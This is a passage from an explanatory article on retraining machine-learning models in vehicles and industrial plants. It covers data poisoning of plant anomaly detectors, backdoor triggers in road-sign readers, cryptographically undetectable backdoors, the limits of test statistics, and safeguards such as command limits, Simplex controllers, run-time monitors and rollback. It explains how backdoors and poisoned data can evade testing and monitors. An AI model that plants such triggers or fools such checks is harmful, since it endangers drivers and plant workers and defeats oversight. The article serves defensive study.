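The researchers then used artificial signals to test attackers who knew less about the detector. When the detector used a different training algorithm from the one the attacker had assumed, between a quarter and two-fifths of the successful attacks still worked. When it used a different type of network, all the attacks failed, because the poisoning weakened the detector's response to the attack but not enough to hide it. An attacker who doesn't know the detector's design is therefore much less likely to succeed, but the design is easier to discover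 if a vendor sells the same detector to hundreds of plants.

A simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, presented a different obstacle. Its 20 ordinary controllers corrected small and medium changes in a sensor's value, but large changes immediately tripped the safety limits and shut the plant down, so the attack could not stay hidden. The researchers had to search at length for manipulations that caused a shutdown only after the false readings had ended. One raised a flow reading by 7 units for just under three hours. Starting the same manipulation at a slightly different time could change the outcome. In the journal version, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, the researchers present the simulation as a sign of how hard it is to poison a system under active control.

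### Attack recordings filed as normal

Careless record keeping can also corrupt a detector's training data. If an engineer records the start of an attack an hour late, the next retraining treats that hour of attack readings as normal operation. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the damage such errors could do. They added attack readings from SWaT to the normal training data for 11 types of detector, in amounts equal to 1, 3, 5 and 10 per cent of that data.

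They scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. The table shows seven of the detectors.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training | Largest loss of F1 | Attack readings missed after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reproducing a sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 | 20% |
| LOF | Density of similar training readings | 0.876 | 0.660 | 14% |
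| Simple autoencoder | Error in reproducing one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 | 20% |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 | 23% |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 | 29% |
| PCA | Fit to the main overall patterns | 0.813 | 0.045 | 31% |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 | 42% |

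For the LSTM autoencoder the last column counts short sequences rather than single readings.

The detectors with the best clean scores were among the most fragile. When randomly chosen attack readings equal to 1 per cent of the normal data were added to the training data, LOF's score fell from 0.876 to about 0.40 and KNN's from 0.848 to about 0.34. KNN is fragile because it treats a reading as normal if it lies close to at least five training readings. An attack that lasts several minutes leaves hundreds of nearly identical readings, so a few of them in the training data are enough to make a similar attack look normal. PCA is steadier because it summarises the whole dataset, and a small number of odd readings barely changes the summary. The isolation forest lost nothing to contamination, but it missed 42 per cent of attack readings even after clean training.

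The results probably exaggerate the danger from a new kind of attack. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random, so the contaminated training set could contain readings taken a second before or after those in the test set. That is a fair test of a repeated attack, but a harsh one for an attack the plant has never seen. The researchers also made the test easier in one way, by resetting each alarm threshold on clean, correctly labelled data. A real plant may have no labelled attacks for checking a retrained detector, and its checking data may contain the same mistakes as its training data.

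Random errors in normal readings did little harm at the one strength the researchers tested. They caution that this result doesn't cover steady or coordinated errors, the kind that move the alarm line in the pressure example.

These experiments rely heavily on SWaT, and all of them concern detectors. They don't measure the effect on a grid's load forecasts or on a controller like the one at ENEOS, though both could learn from bad data in a similar way. If a forecasting model retrained on altered meter readings predicted too little demand, the grid operator would schedule too little generation. If the plant data behind a simulator were wrong, a controller trained on that simulator would learn to run a plant that behaves differently from the real one.

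### Where the bad data could get in

Training data often come from the plant's historian, a server that records what the sensors and controllers report. Developers may combine its data with alarm logs, operators' notes and files from engineering workstations, and an error or an intruder at any of these sources can contaminate the training data.

An attacker could also target the sensors. A large plant may spread them over a wide area while its controllers sit in a guarded building. Kravchik and colleagues argue that an attacker could replace or reprogram a remote sensor, or send false data over its cable or radio link. Backup sensors protect against breakdowns but not necessarily against sabotage, because they are usually in the same place as the main sensors and often come from the same supplier.

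Vendors can connect to a plant's AI in ways the owner can't fully see. CISA notes that some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work, and that a vendor's access to plant data may run through the cloud or another country. If the vendor also retrains the model, the plant's readings go to the vendor and new parameters come back. In February 2023 Yokogawa began offering its control AI for edge controllers, which are industrial computers installed close to the machinery. An owner who buys a device with a pre-trained model may never see the model's training data. If the vendor sends out a new version, the readings of every such device could change at once, as the behaviour of Waymo's cars did after a software release.

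Commercial pressure makes these routes harder to guard. Lee writes that boards and investors are pushing for AI, which leaves less time for testing and reduces scrutiny of new vendors. He also describes intruders already close to the relevant systems. One group spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure, and another attacked Polish energy installations in December 2025, including systems that manage renewable power. Such intruders look for engineering workstations and copy configuration files and alarm data, but Lee doesn't report that any of them altered a model or its training data.

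### Attacks that use AI, and attacks on AI

Much of the news about AI and plant security concerns attackers who use AI as a tool. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) recounts one such attack that Dragos reported. In January 2026, an intruder broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, then used Anthropic's Claude to investigate the network, identify an industrial gateway and a platform for managing plant equipment, and research how to get into them. A plant with no AI can suffer an attack like this, but poisoning requires the plant to have a model and retrain it.

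AI tools could nevertheless make poisoning easier. The strongest laboratory results depended on an attacker with detailed knowledge of the detector and the process, which used to be expensive to acquire. One security specialist told Alspach that studying an obscure industrial system now takes "$3 and three minutes" with a language model. That is surely an exaggeration, but the cost has fallen. Even so, another specialist said that many attacks on OT need nothing novel. An attacker who can open a valve with a stolen password has little reason to spend 15 weeks poisoning a detector, and experts still worry most about equipment exposed to the internet, weak passwords and poorly separated networks.

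Neither CISA nor Lee names a real plant accident that investigators traced to a retrained model, and the attacks in the poisoning studies took place in recordings and simulations. Such an accident could be hard to recognise. Lee says that too many industrial organisations collect too little data from their plants to establish what happened in an incident, or when or why. After a burst in the pressure example, investigators would find a steady climb in the pressure log and an alarm that had stayed almost silent. Unless the plant had kept each week's version of the detector, they might blame a faulty alarm and never learn that its threshold had moved.

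## Why can a retrained model pass its tests and still be unsafe?

Developers usually accept a retrained model when it scores well enough on a set of labelled images. That score is an average, so it can stay almost the same even when the model gets much worse at reading one kind of sign. For example, the sign reader that Gu and colleagues backdoored using a picture of a bomb as the trigger lost about 3 points of average accuracy on clean images but 12 points on clean images of speed-limit signs.

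Rare signs count for little in an average score, so a slight improvement on all the other signs can hide a loss of accuracy on the rare ones. Scoring each class separately solves this problem, but each score is then based on fewer images.

### What 300 clean passes prove

Suppose a model misreads stop signs with an unknown probability p, and each test image is an independent trial. The chance that the model gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a clean result rules out any p that would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest p still in the running satisfies

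(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

95 per cent upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, 300 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1 per cent. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such tests.

| Claimed failure rate | Where such a claim arises | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
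|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | Minimum for SIL 1, per demand | 30 | 47 |
| Below 1 in 100 | Minimum for SIL 2, per demand | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | Minimum for SIL 3, per demand | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 1 billion | The strictest safety-critical systems | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

Frequent retraining makes it more likely that an unsafe model will eventually pass. A model that misreads one stop sign in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a 300-image test that allows no errors. If a team tests 20 such models and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent. A team that retrains every week would test 20 models in five months, and one that keeps adjusting a model until it passes could do so in days.

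### When 300 images show only ten signs

Test images often come from video, so 300 images might show ten signs in 30 frames each. If the model misreads a sign in one frame, it will probably misread it in the next. Survey statisticians use a correction for this kind of clustering:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of images per sign, and r measures how closely the results for one sign agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

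| Agreement between frames, r | Effective trials out of 300 | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

These bounds are rough because the correction is meant for averages, but even modest agreement between frames makes the test much weaker.

Failures also cluster in use. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that the inputs on which software fails tend to lie close together, so a vehicle that enters difficult conditions may fail several times before it leaves them. The first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make another more likely. In their analysis, assuming that test results are independent is sometimes harmless, but their earlier work showed that it can make a reliability claim very optimistic.

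Research has found that a test with a few failures can sometimes give more confidence in a system than a test with none. A poor system whose failures come in long runs can also go a long time without failing, so it could produce a clean test. Isolated failures are evidence that the system does not fail in long runs.

Independent images still have to resemble the conditions of use.

### How far a car would have to drive

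*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a self-driving fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its rate is no higher.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
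|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also assumes a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". They called their figures optimistic, partly because they treated the human death rate as exactly known.

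Fleets have grown since then. At the same pace, the 4,488 cars that Waymo recalled in November 2026 would cover 275 million miles, the lowest mileage threshold for deaths, in about 15 weeks. The 11 billion miles would still take more than 11 years. But the software may change within 15 weeks. Waymo finished replacing its faulty August 2025 release about nine weeks after that release had reached most of the fleet. If the mileage count restarted with every release, that version would have fallen well short of 275 million miles.

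### How much old evidence survives an update

Throwing away all the earlier miles seems wasteful, while counting all of them assumes that the update changed nothing important. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, offer a way to count some of them. Their example is a car that has driven through winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor starts with these judgements:

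- 80 per cent confidence, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios
- 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving

The method considers every set of detailed beliefs that fits these judgements and gives the most pessimistic result. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4 per cent confident that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that to 89.9 per cent, about as much as adding 120 summer ones would. Still more winter driving would add little because the starting judgements limit how far it can raise confidence.

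A retrained model may deserve even less credit. In the example, the car's software stays the same, and statistics on driving conditions support the claim that summer is no worse. We lack such convenient evidence that a retrained model is no worse than its predecessor, and a better average doesn't establish it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work.

Adding the old model's test results to the retrained model's is dangerous. Suppose the old model passed 10,000 tests, and the retrained one then fails 5 of 500. The retrained model's estimated failure rate is 1 in 100 based on its own tests, but 1 in 2,100 based on the combined results. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) describes the same problem with ordinary Bayesian updating, where the more data an engineer has on the old system, the more slowly the estimate approaches the new system's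 true rate.

### A trigger that no test image contains

The failures described so far happen by chance, but an attacker who has planted a backdoor can choose when they happen. Suppose a model reads 3,000 stop signs correctly in testing, which supports the claim that it misreads fewer than 1 in 1,000. If fewer than 1 in 1,000 stop signs have a yellow square on them, that claim can be true even if the model misreads every sign with a square. The attacker can then cause a failure at a busy junction by sticking a yellow square on its stop sign.

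Testers could add stickers to the test images, but they would have to guess which ones. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has about 10^30 possible patterns, before any choice of colour, size or position. Testers don't need an exact match, since a paper Post-it note set off a backdoor that Gu and colleagues had trained with a digital square. Testing a few dozen common stickers is therefore worthwhile. But if the model passes, the developers still learn little about other possible triggers, such as a delivery rider in yellow or a sentence in another language.

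### Searching for the backdoor itself

Instead of guessing triggers, testers can search the model or its training data for traces of one.

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that would make the model give that label to any image. Turning every sign into a speed limit normally takes a large change, so if a small patch is enough, the label is suspect. The method suits a compact trigger like a sticker, but not the faint waves that Barni and colleagues spread over the whole image. It also can't find a suspicious label in the base model that Yao and colleagues tampered with, because they removed the target label from it.

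*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that if an attacker can plant a trigger through false labels, a defender searching for it can learn the same rule. The attacker relies on training to learn, from a certain number of examples, which inputs count as triggers. A defender who has the same number of examples, correctly sorted into triggers and non-triggers, can run the same training.

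Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction succeeded together when the secret rule depended on a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when the rule came from a problem that cryptographers consider hard. Labels from an existing reconstruction method required more examples than exact labels did, especially for complicated rules.

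The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which typically come from staged attacks or from studying an incident. Kaneko's result therefore helps a carmaker most after the first suspicious failure, if the cars kept the images. It concerns recovering a trigger, not detecting whether one exists, and it does not seem to apply to attacks with correct labels, like that of Barni and colleagues.

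**Inspecting activations.** Testers can also examine which units inside the network respond to which images. Gu and colleagues found whole filters devoted to the trigger in the first layer of their digit reader. They found none in the first layer of their road sign reader, probably because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles, but some deeper units responded only to the trigger. Gu and colleagues already knew which images contained the trigger. A tester who doesn't know can look for units that stay inactive on all clean images and remove them, which is called pruning. But an inactive unit may be the one that recognises a rare, genuine sign, so pruning could itself cause a negative flip.

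Stop signs falsely labelled as speed limits in the training data tend to produce different internal values in the model from real speed-limit signs. Developers can use spectral methods to look for such a subgroup within each label, then remove it and retrain the model. This requires the training data, so a customer who receives only the finished parameters can't do it.

### What cryptography can hide

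An attacker who controls the training itself can do more than supply bad data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave two ways for such an attacker to plant a backdoor and proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no practical test will reveal it.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models it works on | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
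| What the attacker changes | Adds a hidden checking routine | Only the random numbers used in training |
| What the tester may examine | The model's answers to any chosen inputs | Every parameter and all the training data |
| What the proof assumes | Some calculations are easy to do but impractical to reverse | Certain mathematical problems, such as ones about lattices, are too hard to solve |
| If someone captures one triggered input | They can't use it to make another | They can trigger the backdoor on any input |

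The signature backdoor treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. A valid signature, which only someone with the attacker's secret key can produce, triggers a hidden routine that determines the model's output. A tester without the key could run the original and tampered models side by side for years without finding an input on which they differ. Someone who reads the parameters might notice the routine, though, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

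The other backdoor contains no such routine. It works on networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never adjusts. The attacker follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but draws those numbers from a doctored source. To tell them from properly drawn ones, an inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard.

Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that further training leaves it unchanged. Retraining would then not remove a signature backdoor. But a developer trying to teach the model a new road sign would presumably notice that it had learned nothing.

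The proof that a backdoor can withstand full inspection doesn't cover the deep networks in cars, where training adjusts every layer. The triggers are also small numerical changes to the input, which a camera looking at a roadside sign would be unlikely to reproduce exactly. An attacker who can send false digital readings from a plant sensor might find it easier to produce them, since they could set the last few decimal places. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through ordinary data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces, so their work doesn't conflict with Kaneko's. But a buyer still can't take a clean scan as proof that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor.

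One remedy is to supply the contractor with the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the training used them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This remedy also works only if the contractor is just renting out computers, because a customer who relies on the contractor's expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.

### A release procedure for a retrained model

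A developer can cover many of these gaps by putting each new version through several different checks before it controls anything.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen set of safety-critical cases | Loss of a known reading, such as the half-hidden stop sign | Cases that nobody stored |
| Limit on negative flips in each class | A class that got worse behind a better average | Small losses in classes with few images |
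| Shadow operation | Changed readings on current, real inputs | Errors that the old and new models share |
| Simulation | Results of the model's own actions, including in scenes too dangerous to stage | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware tests | Faults that appear only with the real camera, computer or brakes | Rare failures, because the tests are short |
| Staged release | Failures in real use, while few vehicles are exposed | Failures too rare to appear in the early vehicles |

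The frozen test cases have to stay out of the training data. Developers also shouldn't use them to choose between dozens of candidate models, because they will eventually pick one that passed by luck. They can add new incidents to the next edition of the set without removing the old cases.

A limit of zero negative flips across all images would block almost every update, since flips occur even between networks trained on the same data. The limit therefore has to be strict for stop signs but can be looser for, say, signs to a museum. To compare the two models, developers can count the images that one classifies correctly and the other doesn't. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the correct one on any such image. Suppose the new model misclassifies 12 stop signs that the old one got right, and correctly classifies 4 that the old one got wrong. A split at least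 that bad would happen by chance only 4 per cent of the time, so the update should fail. If the counts were 5 and 2, the figure would be 23 per cent. That doesn't prove that the model got worse, but it doesn't show that the model is safe either, so the developers would need to test both models on more images of stop signs.

In shadow operation, the new model receives the same live data as the old one, and the system records its answers without acting on them. People then need to check only the cases where the two models disagree, which would be 5,000 images if they differ on 0.5 per cent of a million. The comparison should include the software that uses the model's output. At Waymo, comparing driving decisions as well as predictions could have shown the new version leaving a school bus while the old one waited.

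Comparing a retrained model with an older version can also give different results depending on which older version is used. In the pressure vessel example, the retrained detector gives about one alarm in week 5. The previous week's version would give about four, a difference that is easy to dismiss, while the original detector would give 52.

Shadow operation can't show what happens after the new model acts, because the old one is still in control. Simulation can show this, as in Li and colleagues' tests of updated driving planners, but if the simulator is built from faulty data, a model that suits that data will pass.

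Hardware tests should use the exact file that developers plan to install. Developers often round a model's parameters so that it fits on a small computer, and rounding can turn a barely correct reading into a wrong one, such as the toy reader's score of 0.30 for the half-hidden sign.

Staged release limits the harm from a faulty update, but evidence of the fault takes longer to gather. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week, and an update makes the cars fail at one in 1,000 of them. By the rule of three, the whole fleet would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure within a week. A trial group with 1 per cent of the cars would take almost two years to reach the same chance.

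A well-hidden trigger could pass all six steps. The attacker only needs it to go undetected until the new version is installed on every car.

### Can test results ever be enough?

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is a report by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. It contrasts a leading image classifier's 97 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with the error rate of one in a billion that engineers commonly expect of a safety-critical system. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is enormous, and the committee concluded that existing machine learning methods alone can't close it.

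More test images wouldn't solve the whole problem either. The committee points out that a learned component is valid only if its training data vary in all the ways that matter for recognising something new, and that nobody can check this before deployment. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine learning researchers generally care about average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case.

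Statistical evidence is more convincing when the claim is modest. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that IEC 61508 and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, encourage using operating experience in safety arguments. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes only about 300 independent, representative demands without a failure. An engineer may be able to collect that many for a model that monitors one pump under known conditions. Statistics are much more useful when the domain is restricted in this way. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, told Frueh that safety engineers restrict a system's domain to reach the performance they need, while machine learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere.

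Salako and Zhao found that, even then, an assessor needs enough confidence in the system before testing begins. Without it, and with doubts about whether the test results are independent, a growing run of successes can eventually lower the assessor's justified confidence, because a poor system whose failures come in clusters could also produce long runs of successes. Assessors therefore have to combine test results with other evidence, such as how the developers built the system and what they know about its faults.

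The committee mainly recommends designing the whole system so that it can be safe even though the learned component makes mistakes. That seems right for vehicles, because nobody can list every scene in advance. But the committee also wants developers to detect new situations, collect data on them and retrain, and Dietterich adds that they must then revalidate the system. Each round of retraining may fix a real weakness but make much of the earlier evidence less relevant. The model at the ENEOS plant reportedly stayed in use even after engineers modified the equipment, so they could collect years of evidence about a single version. If a detector is retrained every weekend, they have only a week to collect evidence about each version.

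## What limits the harm when the model is wrong?

A plant can collect years of evidence about the parts that retraining doesn't change, such as a shut-off valve with its own pressure gauge, even if it retrains its model often. Engineers therefore try to make safety depend on those parts, so that a wrong reading by the latest model does limited harm.

Two cases show how far this works. In the first, a car is travelling at 30 mph towards a stop sign half hidden by a branch, and its retrained model no longer recognises the sign. In the second, a retrained model controls the inlet valve of the pressure vessel from the clogged-filter example. The vessel has a design limit of 115, and the model now treats 112 as normal.

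### Limits on the model's commands

The simplest protection is ordinary code that sits between the model and the equipment and rejects certain commands. *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes checks recommended by Michael Hoffman, who wrote a 2026 survey report on AI threats to operational technology (OT) for the SANS Institute, a security training company. He says the code should reject set points outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast they can change, flag anything outside the normal operating range, and require a person to approve changes that affect safety.

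Suppose the plant allows pressure set points from 95 to 108. If the model outputs 112, a range check in the code rejects it. A cap on the rate of change wouldn't be enough by itself, because a model could stay under the cap and still pass 108 by raising the set point by 1 a week. Both checks limit only the command, so if a gauge reads low, the real pressure in the vessel can pass 108 while every command stays in range.

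Command limits don't help with the missed stop sign, because holding 30 mph is an ordinary command. They help more when an error leads to an abnormal command. The Tesla that read a taped 35 mph sign as 85 would have stayed near 35 if separate software had capped its speed at the limit on a map.

The limits also have to cover every route from the model to the equipment. In Hoffman's survey, 26 per cent of working AI deployments could write data or commands to control systems, and for another 26 per cent the respondents weren't sure. The AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor are often separate parties, and none of them documents whether the combined system can send commands. If the owner doesn't know a route exists, they probably haven't put a limit on it.

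### Trips that never learn

If the pressure rises anyway, a fixed trip with its own gauge closes the inlet at 115, whatever the model considers normal.

Roads have no equally good trip for a missed stop sign. The nearest equivalent is automatic emergency braking, which acts when a sensor finds an obstacle ahead. The car brakes if a lorry is already across the junction, but the sensor may detect a cyclist coming out from behind a hedge too late. A trip works best when an instrument can measure the danger directly, and the danger a stop sign warns of may not be visible yet.

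### Handing control to something simpler

A trip stops the process, which may be more than the situation requires. The Simplex architecture instead hands control to a simpler controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a high-performance controller, which here is the trained model, a backup controller designed for safety, and a decision module that switches between them. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup only has to be simple, verified, and able to keep the system safe or make it safe again. Engineers first proposed the design for trying out new controllers and updating old ones on running equipment, so it suits retraining well.

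The decision module has to switch while the backup can still recover the situation. For the pressure vessel, that means

switching point = limit − fastest rise × time the backup needs

If the pressure can rise by 0.2 a second and the backup needs 20 seconds to close the valve, the backup must take over at 115 − 0.2 × 20 = 111. In the clogged-filter example, an hourly reading would probably first exceed 111 by about week 6, roughly a month before the trip was likely to act.

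Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the idea on two machines. The first was a rod that a small neural network balanced upright on a rotating arm. Every two milliseconds, a monitor calculated an index that was 0 when the rod was balanced and 1 at the limit of what the backup was expected to recover from. The backup took over at 1 and returned control only when the index fell to 0.1, which kept the two controllers from swapping back and forth. When someone pushed the rod hard, the backup steadied it and the network resumed control.

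Strictly, the monitor should predict the next state, because a single bad command could push the rod beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out of their test, partly because no command ever did that in their experiments. But a retrained network may give commands that the tested one never gave.

Their second machine was a wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 metres long. The neural network ran in an isolated part of the computer that had access to the camera and the internet. The safe part controlled the motors, had no internet access and used only LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. It capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres a second near an obstacle and at 1 metre a second closer in, and ordered a stop in the innermost zone. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds. In another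 run, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved, but the safe part slowed it down and it still reached the end of the course.

Both tests are demonstrations, so they show that the switch works but not how often it fails. The rover's safe part also couldn't have read a stop sign. A similar system in a car would brake for the lorry, but it would need another source of information to stop at an empty junction.

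### When two safeguards share a cause

A map or a second sensor could supply that information. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI gets confused* (2021), from a German research institute, gives the example of a stop sign on a motorway where the last speed-limit sign read 120. The car shouldn't brake, because the combination is implausible. A map would also help with the half-hidden sign by showing the stop sign the model had missed, unless the sign was too new to be on the map.

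The rule for combining the two sources matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose the model misses 1 stop sign in 1,000 and the map check misses 1 in 100. If the car stops whenever either one reports a sign, it fails only when both miss. If it stops only when both report one, it fails when either misses, which is about 1.1 signs in 100, or eleven times as often as with the model alone. A veto like the one in the motorway example therefore makes sense only where real stop signs almost never occur.

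Under the safer rule, and if the two kinds of miss are unrelated, both fail in 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 case in 100,000. But some causes defeat both. If m is the model's miss rate, c the check's miss rate in other cases, and s the share of the model's misses whose cause also defeats the check, then

rate at which both fail = m × [s + (1 − s) × c]

| Share of the model's misses with a common cause | Both fail, per 100,000 cases | Compared with no common cause |
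|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | – |
| 1% | 2.0 | 2 times |
| 10% | 10.9 | 11 times |
| 50% | 50.5 | 51 times |

If a tenth of the model's misses have a cause that also makes the check fail, the joint miss rate is about 10.9 in 100,000. A check that missed only 1 in 10,000 would lower that rate only to 10.0 in 100,000, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared cause. Finding and removing that cause would help more.

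Safeguards can fail together for physical reasons. A branch that hides a sign from one camera probably hides it from the camera next to it, and two pressure gauges on the same pipe can clog together. Retraining can add other shared causes of failure. If developers retrain the sign reader and the model that checks it on the same images, both learn from the same labelling mistakes. A map built from the fleet's own sign readings would lack many of the signs that the model misses. Safeguards that were independent when engineers approved the design may therefore stop being independent after an update, even if the hardware hasn't changed.

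### Monitors that estimate whether the model is wrong

A run-time monitor estimates, while the system is in use, whether the model is making a mistake. The model's own confidence can be useless for predicting missed objects, even though it is the obvious signal to use. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) studied a detector that finds road users in LiDAR scans. The detector's highest confidence score in each scan predicted misses worse than chance, probably because the scans with misses contained more objects, including some detected with high confidence.

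Their own monitor does better. It summarises the detector's internal values over four successive scans, which span 1.5 seconds, and estimates whether the detector has missed anyone in a strip ahead of the car. The detector missed at least one road user in 918 of the 6,019 test scans, or about 15 per cent. The last column below is calculated from these counts.

| Scans with a miss that the monitor flags | Good scans it also flags | Share of alarms that are real |
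|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

At the most sensitive setting in the table, an alarm raises the probability of a missed road user only from 15 to 18 per cent, and alarms are so frequent that a car braking at every one would hardly move. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a supporting signal that needs little computation, and don't claim that it could assure safety on its own.

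Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, got better results with photographs of people. Their monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose image model and rejects an image when the two don't match. They set it to reject 5 per cent of the images in which the detector had missed nobody. The detector found 64.3 per cent of the people across all images, but 84.5 per cent of those in the images the monitor accepted. The monitor helped much less in rain, snow and fog, where the figure rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. The test also left out rejected images, whereas a car can't skip a difficult scene and has to slow down or hand over control.

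*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports the most encouraging figures. Its monitor caught 29 of 31 silent failures, in which a perception model goes wrong without any warning, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal driving scenarios. With so few scenarios, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent. The paper traces a missed failure to a gap in the monitor's specification, so the monitor's performance depends on what the engineers listed for it to check.

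Attackers and updates can both undermine these monitors. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that an image designed to fool both networks could get past their monitor. Retraining is probably the more common problem. Their study and the LiDAR study kept the detector unchanged, so each monitor learned the internal values of only one version. After an update those values may mean something else, so developers would have to test the monitor again and perhaps retrain it, which they would not have to do for a pressure trip.

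### Going back to an earlier version

Once someone notices a fault, reinstalling an earlier version may be the fastest fix. The developer signs each release with a secret key, and the car installs only files with a valid signature. This stops an intruder from passing off a tampered file as an old release, but it doesn't show that the old release reads road signs correctly.

Going back one version is enough to fix the half-hidden stop sign error, although the car also loses whatever the update had improved. The pressure detector is harder to repair this way. Its alarm line is at 116 in week 11, and the previous week's version would only lower it to 115. The plant needs the original version, with the line at 106, but may have deleted it months ago. A backdoor planted three releases back would also survive a return to the previous release. Choosing a version by its results on a frozen set of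 test cases is therefore safer than choosing it by date.

If other learned software depends on the model's internal outputs, developers have to roll back that software too. They also have to discover the fault before they can roll anything back. At Waymo, more than five weeks passed between the first known school bus failure and the company's approval of a fix.

Automatic rollback is possible in principle. The software that separated the two halves of Nesti and colleagues' rover can shut down a part that runs abnormally and restore a trusted backup, though they didn't test this. But it detects only abnormal execution, such as malicious code might cause, so it wouldn't catch a model that misreads a stop sign while its program runs normally.

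### The person at the controls

Drivers and operators are often the last safeguard, but they may learn of the problem too late. Suppose a car usually starts braking gently 30 metres before the stop line. A driver who relies on it sees nothing wrong until the car passes that point without slowing. At 30 mph, the car travels another 20 metres during the driver's 1.5-second reaction time. That leaves 10 metres for an emergency stop that takes 13, so the car crosses the line at about 14 mph. A driver who watches for the sign instead of waiting for the car to brake can stop in time, but the assistance system then saves little effort.

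Plant operators may have much longer. They had weeks in the clogged-filter example, but the retrained detector raised only about one alarm a week. Too many alarms can be just as bad as too few. More than four in five alarms would be false with the LiDAR monitor at its most sensitive setting in the table, and people soon stop responding to such a system. Zimmermann and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and count it among the main difficulties for monitors.

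Asking a person to confirm a decision doesn't remove the risk either. The remote assistant in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo car that the school bus ahead had no active signals. Nesti and colleagues' rover required an operator to acknowledge each safety stop before the network could drive again. If most stops are needless, the operator may start acknowledging them out of habit.

People also lose skills they don't use. At the ENEOS plant in Japan, anyone hired since the model took control may never have adjusted the column's valves by hand on a normal shift.

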